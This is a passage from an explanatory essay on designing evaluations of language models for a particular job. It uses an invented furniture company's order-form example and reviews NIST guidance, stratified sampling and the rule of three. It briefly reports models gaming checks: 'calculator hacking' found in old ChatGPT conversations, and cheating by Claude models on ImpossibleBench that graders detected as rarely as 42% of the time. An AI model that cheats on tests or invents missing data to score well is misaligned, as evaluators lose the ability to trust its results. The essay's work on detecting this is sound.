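5. Fill the gaps with a random sample of real requests and a separate group of items for each predicted difficulty.
6. Before running the test, fix the scoring rules, the number of items and the result that would change the decision.

A furniture company might want a model to read customers' emails and fill in order forms for a clerk to check. To decide which forms the clerk should compare with the email letter by letter, the company needs to know the model's accuracy on different kinds of order, not just its overall accuracy. A different decision could require a different kind of study. For example, to find out whether clerks work faster with the model, the company would have to compare clerks who use it with clerks who don't.

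The model's training may cause at least two kinds of mistake. If a customer's surname is "Smyht," the model may write "Smith," because that is much more probable text. And if a customer forgets to give a postcode, the model may invent one, because common scoring rules reward a guess over a blank. Both mistakes would look normal on the form, so a clerk who only glanced at it would probably miss them.

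A benchmark for extracting information from documents might match the job but contain hardly any unusual names. The company has to read the questions to check this, though ratings of what each question requires could speed this up. A benchmark that covers neither the job nor its difficulties can still help narrow a list of twenty models to three, if those three are clearly ahead.

To test unusual names, the company could give the model the same email twice, once signed "Smith" and once signed "Smyht." If the model regularly copies "Smith" correctly but changes "Smyht," the name is almost certainly the cause. The company also needs a random sample of real emails, because an analysis of training won't predict every problem. For example, replaying old ChatGPT conversations exposed calculator hacking without anyone having to suspect it first.

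Fixing the rules in advance protects against false alarms. If a company tests a model on 20 groups of items and the model has no special weakness in any of them, the usual 5% threshold still gives a 64% chance that the model will appear weak in at least one group. Any surprising result needs a second test with new items.

The evidence is better for the individual steps of this procedure than for the procedure as a whole. None of the studies described so far had one team use the procedure and another use a standard benchmark, then compared how many failures each team found.

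### How official guidance compares

Official guidance covers most of these steps. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guide deals only with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, these can't meet every objective, but may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

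*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, asks evaluators to state their purpose and define the ability they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. It then asks them to read the items where possible, check that the difficulty is suitable and consider whether there are enough items. The Network also warns that automated grading can draw evaluators towards abilities that are easy to grade, and recommends comparing automated grades with human grades on a representative sample.

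The Network's advice on selecting tests differs from the six steps mainly in its treatment of training, which it mentions only as a source of contamination. It also doesn't cover how to build new tests. An evaluator who followed this advice would ask whether a benchmark resembled the furniture company's emails, but might never think of unusual surnames.

A later NIST draft, AI 200-2, does cover building new tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organizations to develop their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that organizations start with their objectives and then decide what to measure, which matches the first step of the procedure. NIST doesn't claim to have settled the rest, since its list of research questions includes how evaluators should select what to measure.

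US agencies are also starting to combine benchmarks with tests of real work. The General Services Administration runs a platform where agencies try out AI models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST will help it select benchmarks and carry out "hands-on testing within real federal workflows." Another NIST program lets organizations submit their own test sets and learn how leading models perform on them. NIST keeps the data out of the models' training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a company in another field, such as furniture, would still have to run its own test.

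*TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024) proposes a five-part procedure: choose the tasks, the properties of interest, the metrics and the experiments, then run the experiments and analyze them. It recommends drawing test items from the expected use, as in the second and fifth steps above. But it also lists a mismatch between training data and test data as a common fault, and suggests matching the test to either the expected use or the training data. Matching the training data would be a mistake for anyone looking for the failures that McCoy and colleagues predict, which occur where the use differs from the training. *TEL'M* does allow deliberate tests outside the training data.

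A different criticism of NIST's first draft concerns average accuracy. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that a system with 70% accuracy might always fail on the same 30% of tasks or fail on different ones each time. If the furniture company's model always failed on the same kind of email, the company could send those emails to a clerk, but if the failures were unpredictable, the clerk would have to check everything. The researchers recommend running each task several times, and used five runs in their own tests of 14 models. They also want reports to include how serious the failures were, because an average counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each.

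Repeated runs don't replace a larger sample, however. A company that tests a system on 100 emails ten times each learns a lot about how it handles those emails, but little about how it handles kinds of email missing from the sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical model for NIST that separates the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimates how difficult each item is.

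### Five unusual emails in a thousand

The same point about averages applies to the furniture company. As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of its emails contain an unusual name. The model fills in 90% of ordinary forms correctly, but only 50% of those with unusual names. A random sample of 1,000 emails will contain about five unusual ones, so the expected accuracy is:

0.995 × 90% + 0.005 × 50% = 89.8%

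The unusual names lower the average by only 0.2 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n items. Here it is about 0.95 points, nearly five times the drop, so the weakness wouldn't be visible in the average, as with the shift-13 cipher. Scoring the five unusual emails separately wouldn't help much, because a score on five items has a standard error of about 22 points.

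If the company instead tests 500 emails of each kind, the standard error of the gap between them is:

√(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.026

That is 2.6 points, so a 40-point gap would be unmistakable. The company can still calculate the average for normal use by weighting the two scores by their real shares, 99.5% and 0.5%, which again gives 89.8%. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The estimate of the average is slightly less precise because it now depends almost entirely on 500 ordinary emails instead of 995. The next table compares three ways of dividing 1,000 emails.

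| Ordinary emails | Unusual emails | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 5 | 0.95 points | 22 points |
| 900 | 100 | 1.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |

A split of 900 and 100 is probably best for this company. It measures the average almost as well as the random sample, and a gap of 40 points would still be nearly eight times its standard error. An even split makes more sense when the gap might be small and the company needs to measure it accurately.

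The company can also update its forecast by changing the weights, without running a new test. If it expanded abroad and unusual names rose to 5% of emails, the expected accuracy would fall to 88%. This assumes that the model does as well on the new names as on the unusual names already tested, and that the company knows how common they are. A wrong estimate of their share would make the average wrong, but wouldn't affect the scores for the two groups.

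Finding unusual emails can take more work than testing the system on them. The company would have to search about 20,000 real emails to find 100. Changing the names in ordinary emails would take much less work, but customers with unusual names may also write differently in other ways. A few dozen real examples would be a useful check on the altered ones.

The required number of items depends on the precision that the decision needs. Cybenko and colleagues calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true accuracy is. To be 95% confident that a score is within ε of the true accuracy, an evaluator needs at least this many independent items:

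n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 738. Cybenko and colleagues give 738 for a margin of 10 points, but the formula gives only 185 for that margin. They may have meant the full width of the interval, from 5 points below the estimate to 5 points above. The inequality can also overestimate the number of items needed. If the accuracy is close to 90%, about 140 items are enough for a margin of 5 points, based on the standard error formula.

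### When a test finds no failures

The standard error formula doesn't work when a model makes no mistakes, because it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that a model with a perfect score on ten items would never fail. The rule of three is better in this case. It states that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To see why, let p now be the failure rate. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since a perfect result would be surprising if the true rate were any higher:

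(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the furniture company's model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen emails, it could still be getting up to 0.3% of forms wrong. To show that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 emails without a mistake. A model with a perfect score on GDPval's 220 public tasks could still fail up to about 1.4% of similar tasks, which is too high for work where a single mistake could be disastrous.

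The bound applies only to the mix of requests in the sample. A model could fail every time on a kind of email that makes up 0.2% of the total and have a 13.5% chance of handling 1,000 random emails without a mistake. Testing 100 emails of that kind would expose the problem, but someone would first have to think of testing them.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company makes 3,000 emails by putting different names into one template, it has tested many names but only one style of email. The 198 examples per test that people generated with CheckList's templates have the same limitation. They can show whether a model handles one kind of sentence consistently, but they aren't 198 independent samples of what people write.

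Finally, the upper bound depends on how many failures the grader detects. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The lowest detection rate for the Claude models in ImpossibleBench was 42%. At that rate, an evaluator would need more than 7,000 clean results, instead of 3,000, to show that cheating occurs less than once in a thousand tasks.
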